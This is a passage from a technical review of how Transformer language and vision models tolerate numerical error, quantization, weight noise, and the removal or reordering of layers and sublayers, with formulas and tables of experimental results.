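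The correction is unreliable at a few positions. Chen and colleagues excluded about 0.28% of token positions from these averages because the stream's length had changed drastically there. Layers can also amplify errors, and Garcia notes that the deep layers of Pythia-410M do so.

The remaining error in Qwen3-32B mostly rotates the final vector, by about 12.5 degrees on average. The model scores each token by comparing that vector with the token's row in the output matrix. The angle to a typical row changes by only 0.16 degrees, because in a space with thousands of dimensions, most of any rotation is at right angles to any particular row. The top-ranked token still changed at 8% to 13% of positions, depending on the text. Chen and colleagues compared single predictions and did not test how such changes build up when a model writes a long answer.

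### How attention can enlarge an error

Attention sublayers have a source of error that MLP sublayers lack. Each token has a query vector, and its dot product with another token's key vector, divided by $\sqrt{d}$ for vectors of width $d$, gives a score. The softmax then converts the scores $s_i$ into weights that sum to one:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}.$$

The effect of a score error depends on how large the scores are and how sharply the weights favour one token. Suppose a token attends to only two others, and an error lowers the first score by 1%.

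| Scores | First weight before | First weight after | Softmax diagnostic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 3 | 0.731 | 0.723 | 2.5 |
| 40 and 39 | 0.731 | 0.646 | 28 |
| 40 and 30 | 0.99995 | 0.99993 | 0.005 |

The first two rows start with the same weights, but a 1% error is ten times larger in absolute terms when the scores are ten times larger. In the third row the scores are just as large, but the weights are so lopsided that the error hardly matters.

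The change in the output also depends on the value vectors that the weights combine. In the second row, if the values are the single numbers 5 and 3, the output falls from 4.46 to 4.29, or 4%. If they are 5 and −5, it falls from 2.31 to 1.46, or 37%, because the weighted values partly cancel and a small change in the weights then changes the output by a large fraction.

Baek (2025), in *Numerical Fragility in Transformers*, captures these effects in three diagnostics for arithmetic at low precision:

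$$\kappa_{\text{softmax}} = \frac{\|S\|}{\|P\|}\,J, \qquad \chi_{\text{score}} = \frac{\|Q\|\,\|K\|}{\sqrt{d}\,\|P\|}\,J, \qquad \kappa_{\text{val}} = \frac{\|P\|\,\|V\|}{\|A\|}.$$

$Q$, $K$ and $V$ are the queries, keys and values, $S$ contains the scores, $P$ contains the weights, and $A = PV$ is the output. $J$ measures how strongly the weights respond to a small change in the scores. It never exceeds 1/2 and approaches 0 as one weight approaches 1. The first diagnostic gives the last column of the table. The second measures how much error can arise while computing the scores, and the third is large when values cancel. The bound on the output's relative error is proportional to the third diagnostic times a sum that includes the first two.

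Baek then bounds the error that reaches the end of an $L$-layer model. If $M_l$ measures the error that arises in layer $l$, $\epsilon$ is the precision of the arithmetic, and $\rho_k$ is the most that layer $k$'s update can change per unit of change in its input, then to first order

$$R_L \le \epsilon \sum_{l=1}^{L} \frac{M_l}{\|h_L\|} \prod_{k=l+1}^{L} (1 + \rho_k).$$

The product allows for the worst case, in which every later layer enlarges the error as much as it can. With $\rho_k = 0.1$ throughout, an error in the first of 64 layers could grow about 400-fold. No factor is below one, so the bound can't represent the cancellation that Chen and colleagues measured.

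The bound is a useful but weak predictor of which inputs will cause large errors. In 18 runs of GPT-2 at reduced precision, an estimate based on the bound had an average correlation of 0.37 with the actual error. Without the product over later layers, the correlation fell to 0.21. In a separate test with a small ViT, Baek found that the softmax diagnostic rose 16 to 24 training steps before the error did.

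### Weight noise and longer training

Two studies from 2024 suggested that models become easier to damage the longer they train. Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, trained models with 30 to 220 million parameters on 1.5 to 26 billion tokens and then quantized them. Quantization raised the loss more in models that had trained on more tokens, and less in larger models. *Low-Bit Quantization Favors Undertrained LLMs* (2024) fitted a similar law to more than 1,500 quantized checkpoints of Pythia models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters:

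$$\Delta L = 0.017\,\frac{D^{0.53}}{N^{0.23}\,P^{5.5}},$$

where $\Delta L$ is the rise in loss, $D$ the number of tokens, $N$ the number of parameters and $P$ the number of bits. Ten times as many tokens multiply the damage by about 3.4, while ten times as many parameters reduce it by about 40%.

Kumar and colleagues found similar exponents for tokens and parameters, so under their law the damage would stay about the same if the model and dataset both grew tenfold, but under the Pythia law it would double.

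Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, found the same trend with random noise. They trained models with 15 to 90 million parameters on 4 to 128 billion tokens, then added Gaussian noise to the weights, scaled to the spread of the initial weights. The same amount of noise raised perplexity more in models that had trained longer. The increase in loss must have grown even faster with training, because a fixed rise in loss adds fewer points of perplexity to a better model. With enough noise, models that had trained longer ended up worse overall than models that had trained less.

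These results fit an older one for images, in which ViTs with more pretraining also lost more accuracy when several layers were missing. Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping (2025) suggest in *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness* that the cause may be the learning rate (the size of the steps by which training changes the weights) rather than more data. Most training runs lower the learning rate towards the end. In SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, the damage from 4-bit quantization stayed fairly steady over trillions of tokens at a constant learning rate, then rose sharply once the rate began to fall.

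Their controlled experiment separated the two explanations more clearly. They trained a 160-million-parameter model at a constant learning rate, copied it at several points between 12 and 82 billion tokens, and lowered the rate to finish training each copy. Quantization did about as much damage to each copy as to the full run of 100 billion tokens. When they lowered the rate gradually throughout each run, as Kumar and colleagues had done, quantization did more damage after longer training. In a 70-million-parameter model, the damage grew with longer training under both schedules, but more slowly when the rate stayed constant until the final phase.

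Longer training doesn't necessarily make a model fragile, but some evidence still links more training data to fragility. Springer and colleagues lowered the learning rate to zero in every run, so their result doesn't come from comparing finished models with unfinished ones. They also trained their 30-million-parameter model on up to about 4,300 tokens per parameter, compared with 625 for the 160-million-parameter model of Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues. SmolLM3 passed 3,000 tokens per parameter without much change, but only while its learning rate was constant. An experiment that trains a range of models on several thousand tokens per parameter, and lowers their learning rates in the same way, would help settle the question.

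A likely link between the learning rate and fragility is the curvature of the loss. If small random changes with variance $\sigma^2$ are made independently to every weight near a minimum, the expected rise in loss is roughly

$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta L] \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\sigma^2\,\mathrm{tr}(H),$$

where $\mathrm{tr}(H)$ is the sum of the loss's curvatures along all the weights. Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues found that this sum jumped when the learning rate fell, much as the quantization damage did. Higher peak learning rates gave both lower curvature and less damage.

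*Sharpness-aware* training tests the idea more directly by favouring weights whose loss stays low when they are changed slightly. In *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026), it reduced the loss increase caused by 4-bit quantization from 0.14 to 0.08 in a 60-million-parameter model trained on 24 billion tokens. With the largest token budgets, up to 192 billion, it cut the damage by a factor of two to three. It also reduced the damage from Gaussian weight noise.

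Quantizing a model may make it less sensitive to further noise. *Smaller = Weaker?* (2025) compared full-precision and quantized code-writing models under Gaussian and uniform weight noise at five levels from 0.0001 to 0.01. The quantized versions generally withstood the noise better, especially at 0.003 and above. But these levels are absolute, so the same level is a larger relative disturbance in a model with smaller weights.

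### Self-repair

Later layers can also compensate for a removed component, an effect that researchers call self-repair. They measure it by comparing the component's direct and total effects. The direct effect is what the component's output adds to a token's logit, with everything else held fixed. The total effect is how much the logit changes when they remove the component and let later layers react.

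In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) tested a 32-layer language model with 7 billion parameters on 1,209 factual prompts. They replaced the output of one sublayer at a time with its output on other prompts. When they replaced the output of an attention sublayer in the middle of the network, changes in later sublayers restored about 70% of the drop in the top token's logit. Some of this came from a later attention sublayer that contributed more. The rest came from late MLP sublayers, which normally lower the top token's logit and now lowered it less. The model compensated in this way even though it was trained without dropout, which earlier researchers had suspected was the cause.

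Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found the effect for single attention heads on ordinary text, in several model families. They define it as

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{direct effect}.$$

If a head adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit, but removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is $-0.2 - (-0.5) = 0.3$. Repair was usually incomplete and varied widely between tokens. Occasionally it exceeded the head's contribution, so removing the head raised the correct token's logit.

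Part of the repair needs no reaction from any later sublayer. Before computing the logits, the model divides the final stream by a scale $S$ that is proportional to the stream's length. Removing a head that agrees with the rest of the stream shortens it, so the new scale $S'$ is smaller and everything that remains counts for more:

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \Big(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\Big)\,\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{direct effect}.$$

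Suppose the original logit is 15, the head contributed 0.5, and $S/S' = 1.02$. The first term is then 0.30 and the second is −0.51, so the 2% change in scale offsets more than half of the loss and the logit falls by only 0.21.

Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalization offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average. The figure is rough, partly because they counted negative offsets as zero. Rescaling multiplies every logit by the same factor, so it can restore the model's confidence but not the ranking of the tokens. How often the stream shrinks also depends on what replaces the head's output. For one head in Pythia-160M, the stream shrank on 91% of the tokens tested when they substituted the head's output from other text, and on all of them when they substituted zeros.

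Another part of the compensation comes from neurons that normally cancel some of the head's contribution. If a head adds 1.0 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3. A few neurons often account for much of this compensation. For one head in Llama-7B, the strongest compensating neuron offset at least 10% of the head's direct effect in over 40% of the cases tested.

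### Why a small effect doesn't mean an unused component

A removal test measures only the total effect. If later components fully compensate for a removed head, the output stays the same, just as it would if the head had never contributed. McGrath and colleagues found that direct and total effects disagreed in most layers of their model, and that the direct effect was usually larger. So a model that keeps its accuracy when a layer is removed may still rely on that layer when it is present.

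The direct effect alone is no better a measure of importance. In the same model, early layers had almost no direct effect but a large total effect, because later layers depended on their output. Measuring both effects can reveal compensation, and removing a component together with its suspected backups can show whether the backups made it seem unimportant.

Rushing and Nanda think the problem is manageable for researchers who only want to find which components matter for a task. A few components usually matter far more than the rest, so they still stand out after partial repair. Researchers are most likely to misclassify borderline components and those that later layers replace almost completely.

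## Experiments that remove or reorder whole layers

A trained Transformer usually works almost as well after losing any one layer except the first. The results vary much more when several layers are missing, and researchers disagree about which layers are least needed.

### Image models

Bhojanapalli and colleagues found that removing any one layer except the first did little harm to the ViTs they tested. The effect was smaller in larger models and in models pretrained on only 1.3 million images.

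Accuracy fell gradually as more randomly chosen layers were removed, and it fell fastest in the smaller models. Models pretrained on more images again lost more accuracy when layers were removed, even though they handled corrupted photographs better.

Early layers after the first also matter in ViTs. In a ViT-Base pretrained on 300 million images, Bhojanapalli and colleagues blocked attention between patches in some layers, leaving only attention between the patches and the CLS token. Doing this in the last layers had relatively little effect, but doing it in the first layers significantly reduced accuracy. Patches evidently need to exchange information early, while the last layers mostly gather it into the CLS token.

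### Deleting and swapping single layers in language models

When Belrose and colleagues deleted the layers of Pythia 6.9B one at a time, perplexity rose almost imperceptibly for every layer except the first. The other 31 layers still contributed to the model's predictions, though. Belrose and colleagues compared each layer's update with the gradient of the loss, which points in the direction that raises the loss fastest. To a first approximation, an update lowers the loss if its cosine similarity to the gradient is negative.

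In every layer, this cosine was negative at least 95% of the time. Its magnitude never exceeded 0.05, but that is still far from chance, since only 5% of pairs of random vectors with as many coordinates (8.4 million) had a cosine below −0.0006. Each layer seems to improve the prediction slightly, which would explain why removing one does so little harm.

Lad and colleagues tested deleting and swapping layers in eight models: four GPT-2 models with 12 to 48 layers and 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters, and four Pythia models with 24 or 32 layers and 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In a swap, they exchanged two adjacent layers, so the order 1-2-3-4-5 became 1-2-4-3-5. In the matching deletion, they removed layer 3, leaving 1-2-4-5. Comparing the two shows whether layer 3 is still useful when it runs late.

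Transformers mostly keep working when a layer in the middle of the network is deleted or swapped with its neighbour. Swapping neighbouring layers did less harm than deleting one, which suggests that neighbouring layers' updates depend only weakly on each other. Across deletions and swaps, the models kept 72% to 95% of their original top-1 predictions. That range must exclude interventions on the first layer, which were catastrophic.

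At 95% agreement, the damaged model's top choice still differs from the intact model's about once every 20 tokens, so a paragraph it writes would soon depart from what the intact model would have written. At 72%, the top choice differs more than a quarter of the time.

### The first layer and the last

Lad and colleagues found that a language model spreads its probability over a great many tokens when its first layer is removed. They suggest that the first layer is an extension of the embedding. In Pythia, where the attention and MLP sublayers run in parallel, the first MLP sublayer receives only the current token's embedding, so it works like a second lookup table. When the first layer is missing, the second layer receives raw embeddings, which are unlike anything it received in training.

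The size of the updates supports the same conclusion. In the idealized stream described earlier, the first updates are about as large as the stream they are added to, and later ones are much smaller relative to it. Deleting the first layer therefore changes the next layer's input far more than deleting a later layer would.

The fragile region often extends beyond the first layer. The table shows how much removing a single layer raised perplexity on WikiText-2 in two models Garcia tested. Garcia counts layers from 0, so layer 1 is the second layer.

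| Model | Layer removed | Rise in perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B (36 layers) | 1 | 23.0% |
| | 6 | 73.9% |
| | 7 | 9.6% |
| | 10 | 6.6% |
| | 17 | 2.5% |
| | 32 | 11.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B (32 layers) | 2 | 24.1% |
| | 3 | 20.2% |
| | 11 | 9.2% |
| | 25 | 9.2% |

The damage from removing a layer does not always fall smoothly with distance from the input. In Qwen3-8B, removing layer 6 did about three times as much harm as removing layer 1 and nearly eight times as much as removing layer 7. Testing only every fifth layer could miss such an outlier.

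The evidence about the last layer is mixed. In Lad and colleagues' experiments, swapping the last two layers ruined the predictions of Pythia models but left those of GPT-2 models largely intact. When Men and colleagues deleted the last layer of Llama 2 7B, perplexity rose from 7.60 to 13.37. They think the end of this layer is effectively part of the step that turns the stream into token probabilities. Lad and colleagues also say that deleting the last layer breaks the model, which is hard to reconcile with Belrose and colleagues' finding that deleting it from Pythia 6.9B did negligible harm.

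### Four proposed stages of inference

Models tolerate disruption to their middle layers better than to their first and last layers. Lad and colleagues started from this pattern and hypothesize that language models process text in four stages, carried out by layers at different depths.

| Stage | Where | Proposed work | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detokenization | First layers | Joins fragments into words and names | Attention concentrates on the previous five tokens |
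| Feature engineering | Rest of the first half | Builds up information about meaning and context | Classifiers can read more about a word's meaning from the stream |
| Prediction ensembling | From about halfway | Turns that information into candidates for the next token | Neurons that promote particular tokens become common |
| Residual sharpening | Last layers | Removes leftover information and adjusts confidence | Neurons that suppress particular tokens outnumber those that promote them |

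They located the boundary near the middle with the logit lens, which applies each model's final output step to the stream after every layer to get a provisional next-token prediction. These predictions got only slightly closer to the final one in the first half of the network and approached it much faster in the second. Token-promoting neurons also appeared at about the midpoint and were most common around 85% of the way through.

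Ensembling may explain why models tolerate losing a middle or later layer. If many neurons each contribute to the prediction of the next token, removing one layer removes only some of those contributions. To test this, Lad and colleagues trained small classifiers on neuron activations to predict whether the next token would end in "ing". Classifiers that used several neurons did better than those that used one, and sometimes better than the model itself. This is weak evidence for ensembling, because a classifier with more inputs will usually do better however the neurons work together.

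Voting also can't explain why layers in the feature-engineering stage are easy to remove, since by this account they aren't yet voting on a token. "Sharpening" doesn't always describe the last layers well either, because in some Pythia models the provisional prediction becomes less confident at the end. Lad and colleagues describe the boundaries between stages as fuzzy and expect different kinds of token to follow different paths. The stages are a useful summary of how average behaviour changes with depth, but the deletion results would look much the same if the changes were gradual.

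### When several layers are missing

Garcia's measurements on the 24-layer GPT-2 Medium show how damage accumulates. The last column converts each rise in perplexity into a rise in loss per token.

| Layers removed | Perplexity | Rise in perplexity | Rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.19 | – | – |
| 5 | 20.17 | 5.1% | 0.050 |
| 15 | 20.23 | 5.4% | 0.053 |
| 13 | 20.43 | 6.5% | 0.063 |
| 5 and 15 | 21.45 | 11.8% | 0.111 |
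| 5, 13 and 15 | 23.46 | 22.3% | 0.201 |

Removing layers 5 and 15 together causes a rise of 11.8%, more than the 10.5% sum of their separate rises. Part of this gap exists because percentages compound. Independent rises of 5.1% and 5.4% would give $1.051 \times 1.054 = 1.108$, or 10.8%. Increases in loss can be added directly, so they are the better guide. Removing each layer separately increases the loss by a total of 0.103, while removing both increases it by 0.111, about 8% more.

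The excess is harder to dismiss when three layers are missing. The separate losses sum to 0.165, but the actual loss is 0.201, or 22% more. Removing layer 13 adds a loss of 0.063 in the intact model and 0.090 in a model that already lacks layers 5 and 15. Garcia suggests that each removal disturbs the input to later layers. Layers 5 and 15 might instead help compensate when layer 13 is missing, in which case removing all three also removes that compensation. Both explanations are consistent with these figures.

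### More layers, or a smaller share of them?

Lad and colleagues stated in the abstract of their first version, from 2024, that models with more layers are more robust. They removed this claim from the abstract in the 2025 revision, but still suggest in an appendix that extra layers may provide more redundancy.

Dropping the claim was sensible, because Lad and colleagues' comparison couldn't support it. GPT-2 XL and Pythia 1.4B have almost the same number of parameters, but GPT-2 XL has 48 layers and Pythia 1.4B has 24, so deleting one layer removes about 2% of the first model's layers and 4% of the second's. The GPT-2 models were also trained with dropout, which may encourage redundancy, and they run their sublayers in sequence, whereas Pythia runs them in parallel. Lad and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell which of these differences matters.

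Garcia ran the same test on Pythia-1.4B and the 36-layer Qwen3-8B, choosing layers by interchange distance, which is how much the output changes when two layers are swapped.

| Layers removed | Pythia-1.4B: share of layers | Rise in loss | Qwen3-8B: share of layers | Rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 0.10 | 3% | 0.02 |
| 3 | 13% | 0.48 | 8% | 0.10 |
| 5 | 21% | 1.56 | 14% | 0.37 |

Removing five layers from each model raises the loss about four times as much in Pythia as in Qwen, the deeper model. But removing three layers from Pythia takes out nearly the same share as removing five from Qwen, and Pythia's loss then rises only 1.3 times as much as Qwen's. Most of Qwen's apparent advantage therefore comes from losing a smaller share of its layers. The two models also differ in size and training, so the remaining gap is weak evidence about the effect of depth.

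Sun, Pickett and colleagues (2024), in *Transformer Layers as Painters*, made a cleaner comparison within one model family. They skipped runs of middle layers in Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, which have 32, 40 and 80 layers. Performance declined in much the same way in all three models when plotted against the percentage of layers skipped. A fifth of the layers is about six in the smallest model and 16 in the largest, so the largest can lose more layers, though apparently not a larger share of them.

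In other experiments that removed the same share of each model, larger size helped slightly or had mixed effects. Men and colleagues removed about a quarter of the parameters from two models from the Chinese company Baichuan. The 7-billion-parameter model kept 85% of its average benchmark score, and the 13-billion-parameter model kept 87%.

Yun, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locality-Aware Redundancy Pruning for LLM Depth Compression*, removed 9 of 36 layers from Qwen3-8B and 11 of 40 from Qwen3-14B. Qwen3-8B lost 23% of its accuracy on nine benchmarks and Qwen3-14B lost 26%, but perplexity rose elevenfold in the 8B model and only threefold in the 14B model.

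These comparisons make it less certain how much size itself helped in the ViT experiments, which compared models with the same number of layers missing. Replotting those results by the share of layers missing would show how much of the benefit remains.

GPT-2 Medium and Pythia-1.4B both have 24 layers, but GPT-2 Medium tolerated missing layers better in the tests described above. Removing the least harmful layer raised perplexity by 5.1% in GPT-2 Medium and 11.0% in Pythia. With three layers missing, the increases were 22.3% and 61.8%. The two tests used different amounts of text and context, but that alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap. Dropout may contribute to GPT-2's tolerance, as may any other difference in how the two families were built and trained.

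### Running layers out of order or all at once

Sun and colleagues also tested several changes to how the middle layers ran, without removing any. Their main tests used Llama 2 7B without retraining. They scored each altered model on five benchmarks, scaled so that 0 is guessing and 1 is the intact model's score, and took the median.

Replacing the middle layers with copies of the centre layer did by far the most damage, quickly reducing the model's performance to chance. Skipping the middle layers did less harm, running them side by side and averaging their outputs did less still, and running them in reverse order did even less. Running them in random order did the least harm of the five changes.

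Layers can evidently be useful even on kinds of input they didn't receive in training. Their original order still matters, since models perform better with layers in random order than in reverse. A random order preserves the relative order of half of all pairs of layers on average, while reversal preserves none.

Sun and colleagues explain these results by comparing layers to painters who pass a canvas down a line. Each painter understands what the others have painted and can add to it, even out of turn. The middle layers' residual streams do have high cosine similarity to one another. In Llama 2 13B, the middle layers form one large group, separate from the first four layers and the last one or two.

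The layers share a format, but they aren't duplicates. Copying the centre layer over the others was harmful because it added the same kind of update again and again, which made the stream drift away from its normal range.

The side-by-side test is harder to interpret than it looks. Suppose that $M$ layers all receive the same stream $x$ and that layer $i$ would add $g_i(x)$. Each layer's output is $x + g_i(x)$, so averaging the outputs gives

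$$x + \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} g_i(x).$$

When $M$ layers run side by side, they no longer receive one another's updates, but the total update is also $M$ times smaller than if the updates had been added. With ten layers, each contributes only a tenth of its usual amount. Some of the damage may come from the smaller update rather than from the loss of sequence.

Running the same set of layers three times, feeding the average back in after each pass, improved the results enough to make this the best variant overall. Sun and colleagues suggest that some layers contribute only after others have added something they can use. Another possible explanation is that extra passes make up for averaging, which shrinks the total update. If the updates change little between passes, $k$ passes add about $k/M$ of the normal total, so the best number of passes should grow in proportion to $M$. Sun and colleagues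 found roughly this relationship, except when they ran nearly all the layers in parallel. Adding the updates instead of averaging them would help distinguish the two explanations.

Mistral 7B behaved much like Llama 2 7B, but Pythia 6.9B was less robust, especially to changes in layer order. When layers ran in parallel, performance declined gradually on every benchmark except GSM8K, a set of math word problems, where it fell sharply. BERT-Large, an older 24-layer model, also declined gradually under most of the changes, but its standard test includes fine-tuning, which gave it a chance to adapt to them.

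### What brief retraining restores

Gromov and colleagues argued in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers* (2024) that a language model can do without many of its deep layers if it is briefly retrained after they are removed. Because the model is retrained, its recovery shows only that the remaining layers can learn to work without the removed ones, not that they never needed them.

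Garcia's results for Qwen3-8B suggest that brief retraining repairs about half the damage from removing layers. Garcia kept the remaining original weights fixed and trained small additional matrices for 200 steps, a method called LoRA that takes little compute. This reversed 48% to 60% of the rise in perplexity caused by the removal, not counting the improvement from training on text similar to the test text.

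Sun and colleagues skipped different numbers of layers in Llama 2 7B and fine-tuned all the weights for one pass through the training questions of ARC, a science exam benchmark. Fine-tuning helped when fewer than 30% of the layers were missing and hurt when more were. They compared the fine-tuned models with models that had skipped layers but no fine-tuning, so some of the benefit may come from practice on science questions rather than from compensating for the missing layers. The harm above 30% might also depend on the training settings, since they report only one learning rate and one pass through the data.

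### Middle, late or spread out

Nearly all these studies agree that the early layers are a poor place to cut. They disagree about the rest of the network.

Men and colleagues removed single layers from Llama 2 7B and Baichuan2-7B and found that the layers the models could do without were mostly in the middle and later parts, except for the last layer. They then removed about 27% of Llama 2 7B's parameters by deleting the layers with the lowest Block Influence. The shortened model kept 86% of the original's average score on 13 benchmarks.

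The results behind that average varied widely by task. The score on the multiple-choice exam MMLU fell only from 45.4 to 44.0, while the score for summarizing news articles fell from 19.4 to 0.7. A layer that is barely needed for answering multiple-choice questions can therefore be essential for writing a summary. The average also includes two tests on which the intact model did no better than guessing, so its scores on them could not meaningfully drop.

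In *Post-LayerNorm Is Back*, which is mainly about a new architecture, Chen and Wei (2026) take nearly the opposite view of late layers. They describe the first few layers as crucial and deeper layers as increasingly significant. Men and colleagues also found a critical layer at the very end, and the two positions would conflict less if the importance of late layers were concentrated there. But Garcia's results for Qwen3-8B suggest that it extends further back, since removing layer 32, three places before the last, raised perplexity more than four times as much as removing layer 17.

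In Llama-3.1-8B, removing either layer 11, in the middle of the network, or layer 25, in the late part, raised perplexity by 9.2%. Removing three neighbouring layers from either region raised it by about 40%, but removing two middle layers and one late layer (10, 11 and 25) raised it by only 28%.

Yun and colleagues think methods disagree because model families differ. They measured the cosine similarity between the streams entering every pair of layers in five models. Similarity fell faster with the distance between layers in Llama, OLMo and Mistral than in the two Qwen3 models, where even distant layers remained fairly similar. The average similarity is about 0.45 in Llama-3.1-8B and 0.62 in Qwen3-8B. They conclude that redundancy is concentrated in particular regions of Llama, OLMo and Mistral but spread across the depth of Qwen.

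Their method, LoRP, groups similar layers and removes up to one layer from each group, then takes any others from the groups whose layers are most alike. It forms more groups when similarity is widespread, as it is in Qwen, so the removals there are more spread out. The next table compares LoRP with two older methods, which choose layers by how much their removal affects the model's predictions. Each method removed seven layers without retraining. Perplexity is averaged over three text collections, and accuracy over nine benchmarks.

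| Model | Method | Layers removed | Perplexity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | – | 8.5 | 67.8 |
| | Shortened LLaMA | 8–12, 25, 26 | 18.6 | 49.4 |
| | LoRP | 10, 22–27 | 42.0 | 57.2 |
| | SLEB | 10–12, 19, 24–26 | 679.2 | 44.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | None | – | 13.7 | 68.1 |
| | Shortened LLaMA | 2, 15–18, 20, 21 | 21.1 | 54.9 |
| | LoRP | 3, 11, 20, 29–32 | 27.9 | 56.7 |
| | SLEB | 2, 15, 16, 20, 21, 26, 32 | 79.0 | 48.5 |

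Whether Llama's spare layers seem to be in the middle or near the end depends on the metric. Removing mostly middle layers preserved perplexity much better, while removing mostly late layers kept accuracy almost eight points higher. Qwen shows the same trade-off, but the difference in accuracy is less than two points.

Which layers are removed together matters as much as where they are in the model. Shortened LLaMA and SLEB each chose seven layers to remove from Llama. Five of the seven were the same, yet perplexity was 36 times as high with one set removed as with the other. Labeling each layer individually as important or spare could not predict this difference.

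Garcia's removal tests conflict with Yun and colleagues' description of the two families. In Qwen3-8B, the least harmful set of three layers that Garcia found was close together in the middle (layers 15, 17 and 20), and spreading the removals out did more harm. In Llama, the best set came from two separate regions. If similarity reliably predicted which layers a model can lose, these results should have been reversed. The tests differ in several ways; for example, Garcia removed fewer layers and measured only perplexity. Yun and colleagues also caution that layers with similar streams don't necessarily perform the same function.

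Yun and colleagues' results support the claim that some model families tolerate layer removal much better than others. OLMo-3-7B and Llama-3.1-8B both have 32 layers and started with similar accuracy. After LoRP removed nine layers from each, OLMo lost 12% of its accuracy and Llama lost 23%. Yun and colleagues don't know why families differ. They list normalization, the ratio of depth to width and the pretraining recipe among the possible causes, and note that separating them would require training models that differ in only one of these.

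## Experiments that remove attention and MLP sublayers separately

Removing attention and MLP sublayers separately shows which kind a model depends on more, and the results so far conflict. Bhojanapalli and colleagues found that ViTs tolerate losing some MLP sublayers better than losing the same number of attention sublayers. In language models, removing MLP sublayers usually does much more harm than removing attention sublayers.

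### Language models can lose much of their attention

In *What Matters in Transformers?*, He, Sun and colleagues (2024) compared removing attention sublayers with removing MLP sublayers in several open language models. They scored each sublayer's importance using cosine similarity, then removed the lowest-scoring ones all at once, without retraining. The table shows average accuracy on eight multiple-choice benchmarks.

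| Model | Layers | Intact | Without 8 attention sublayers | Without 8 MLP sublayers | Without 8 whole layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 32 | 70.3 | 69.8 | 53.4 | 58.6 |
| Llama 2 13B | 40 | 68.2 | 68.1 | 61.9 | 60.7 |
| Llama 2 70B | 80 | 73.9 | 73.7 | 72.5 | 67.7 |

Removing eight attention sublayers lowered each model's performance by half a point at most, while removing eight MLP sublayers lowered it by six points in Llama 2 13B and seventeen in Mistral 7B. When He and colleagues ranked both kinds of sublayer together and removed the lowest-scoring first, about the first 14 removed from Mistral and the first 18 from Llama 2 13B were all attention sublayers. Most of these were in the deeper part of the network.

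However, an MLP sublayer has about four times as many parameters as an attention sublayer in Mistral 7B, and about twice as many in Llama 2 13B. Mistral scored 67.3 without 12 attention sublayers (about 0.5 billion parameters) and 66.9 without 4 MLP sublayers (about 0.7 billion), so neither kind was clearly easier to remove per parameter. In Llama 2 13B, attention was still easier to remove. The model scored 66.1 without 16 attention sublayers and 61.9 without 8 MLP sublayers, which have about the same total number of parameters.

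The cosine score could have biased the comparison by picking attention sublayers from places where removal does little harm and MLP sublayers from places where it does more. Tyukin, Dovonon and colleagues (2024), in *Attention Is All You Need But You Don't Need All Of It*, avoided this by always removing sublayers from the end of the network. Llama 2 13B averaged 58.5 on four benchmarks when intact, 56.8 without attention in the last third of its layers, and 48.2 without MLPs in those layers. Llama 2 7B averaged 54.3, 52.5 and 43.4 in the same three conditions. Removing MLPs therefore hurt both models more than removing attention, even when the cosine score didn't choose the sublayers.

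Which type of sublayer matters more depends on the task. On MMLU, Llama 2 13B fell from 55.4 to 51.3 without late attention but only to 53.4 without late MLPs, and the 7B model also scored lower without late attention. The big difference in the averages came from tests such as HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible ending to a passage. The 13B model scored 80.1 on HellaSwag without late attention and 56.9 without late MLPs. In He and colleagues' experiment, removing MLPs also did no more harm to Llama 2 13B on MMLU than removing attention, as the model scored 54.5 after losing eight sublayers of either type. Mistral, however, scored 62.2 without the attention sublayers and 53.3 without the MLP sublayers.

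The usual way of scoring the two tests might explain this. MMLU requires only that the model give the right answer letter a higher probability than the other letters. HellaSwag compares the probabilities of whole endings, so small errors at each token can add up. Neither study tested this explanation.

### Size helps with missing attention but not with missing MLPs

Removing half the attention sublayers lowered Llama 3 8B's average score on four benchmarks from 67.6 to 55.4, but lowered Llama 3 70B's only from 75.1 to 73.3. Guessing would score about 31 on average, so the smaller model lost a third of its margin over guessing, while the larger one lost 4%.

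Most of the smaller model's loss came when the number of attention sublayers removed rose from 12 to 16, out of 32. Its MMLU score fell from 63.9 to 38.2. Either one of those last four sublayers was essential for MMLU, or the model could no longer make up for so many missing at once.

The next table makes the same comparison for MLP sublayers and whole layers, using He and colleagues' results for Llama 2. It gives the relative drop in average accuracy when each model loses the same share of its sublayers or layers.

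| Removed | Share | Llama 2 13B | Llama 2 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 20% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Attention | 40% | 3.1% | 0.1% |
| Attention | 50% | 4.8% | 3.2% |
| MLP | 10% | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| MLP | 20% | 9.2% | 10.8% |
| Whole layers | 10% | 3.5% | 8.4% |
| Whole layers | 20% | 11.0% | 26.4% |

The larger model coped better with missing attention, though its advantage was much smaller than in Llama 3. It had no advantage with missing MLPs, and it did far worse with missing whole layers. That last result conflicts with *Transformer Layers as Painters*, which found that Llama 2 models of different sizes decline similarly when they lose the same share of their layers. That study skipped runs of middle layers, while He and colleagues chose layers by score, and the scores may have been a poor guide to which layers the 70B model could lose. Depth, width and parameter count increase together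 in both families, so these results can't show which of them helps a model do without attention.

### Image models need their attention more

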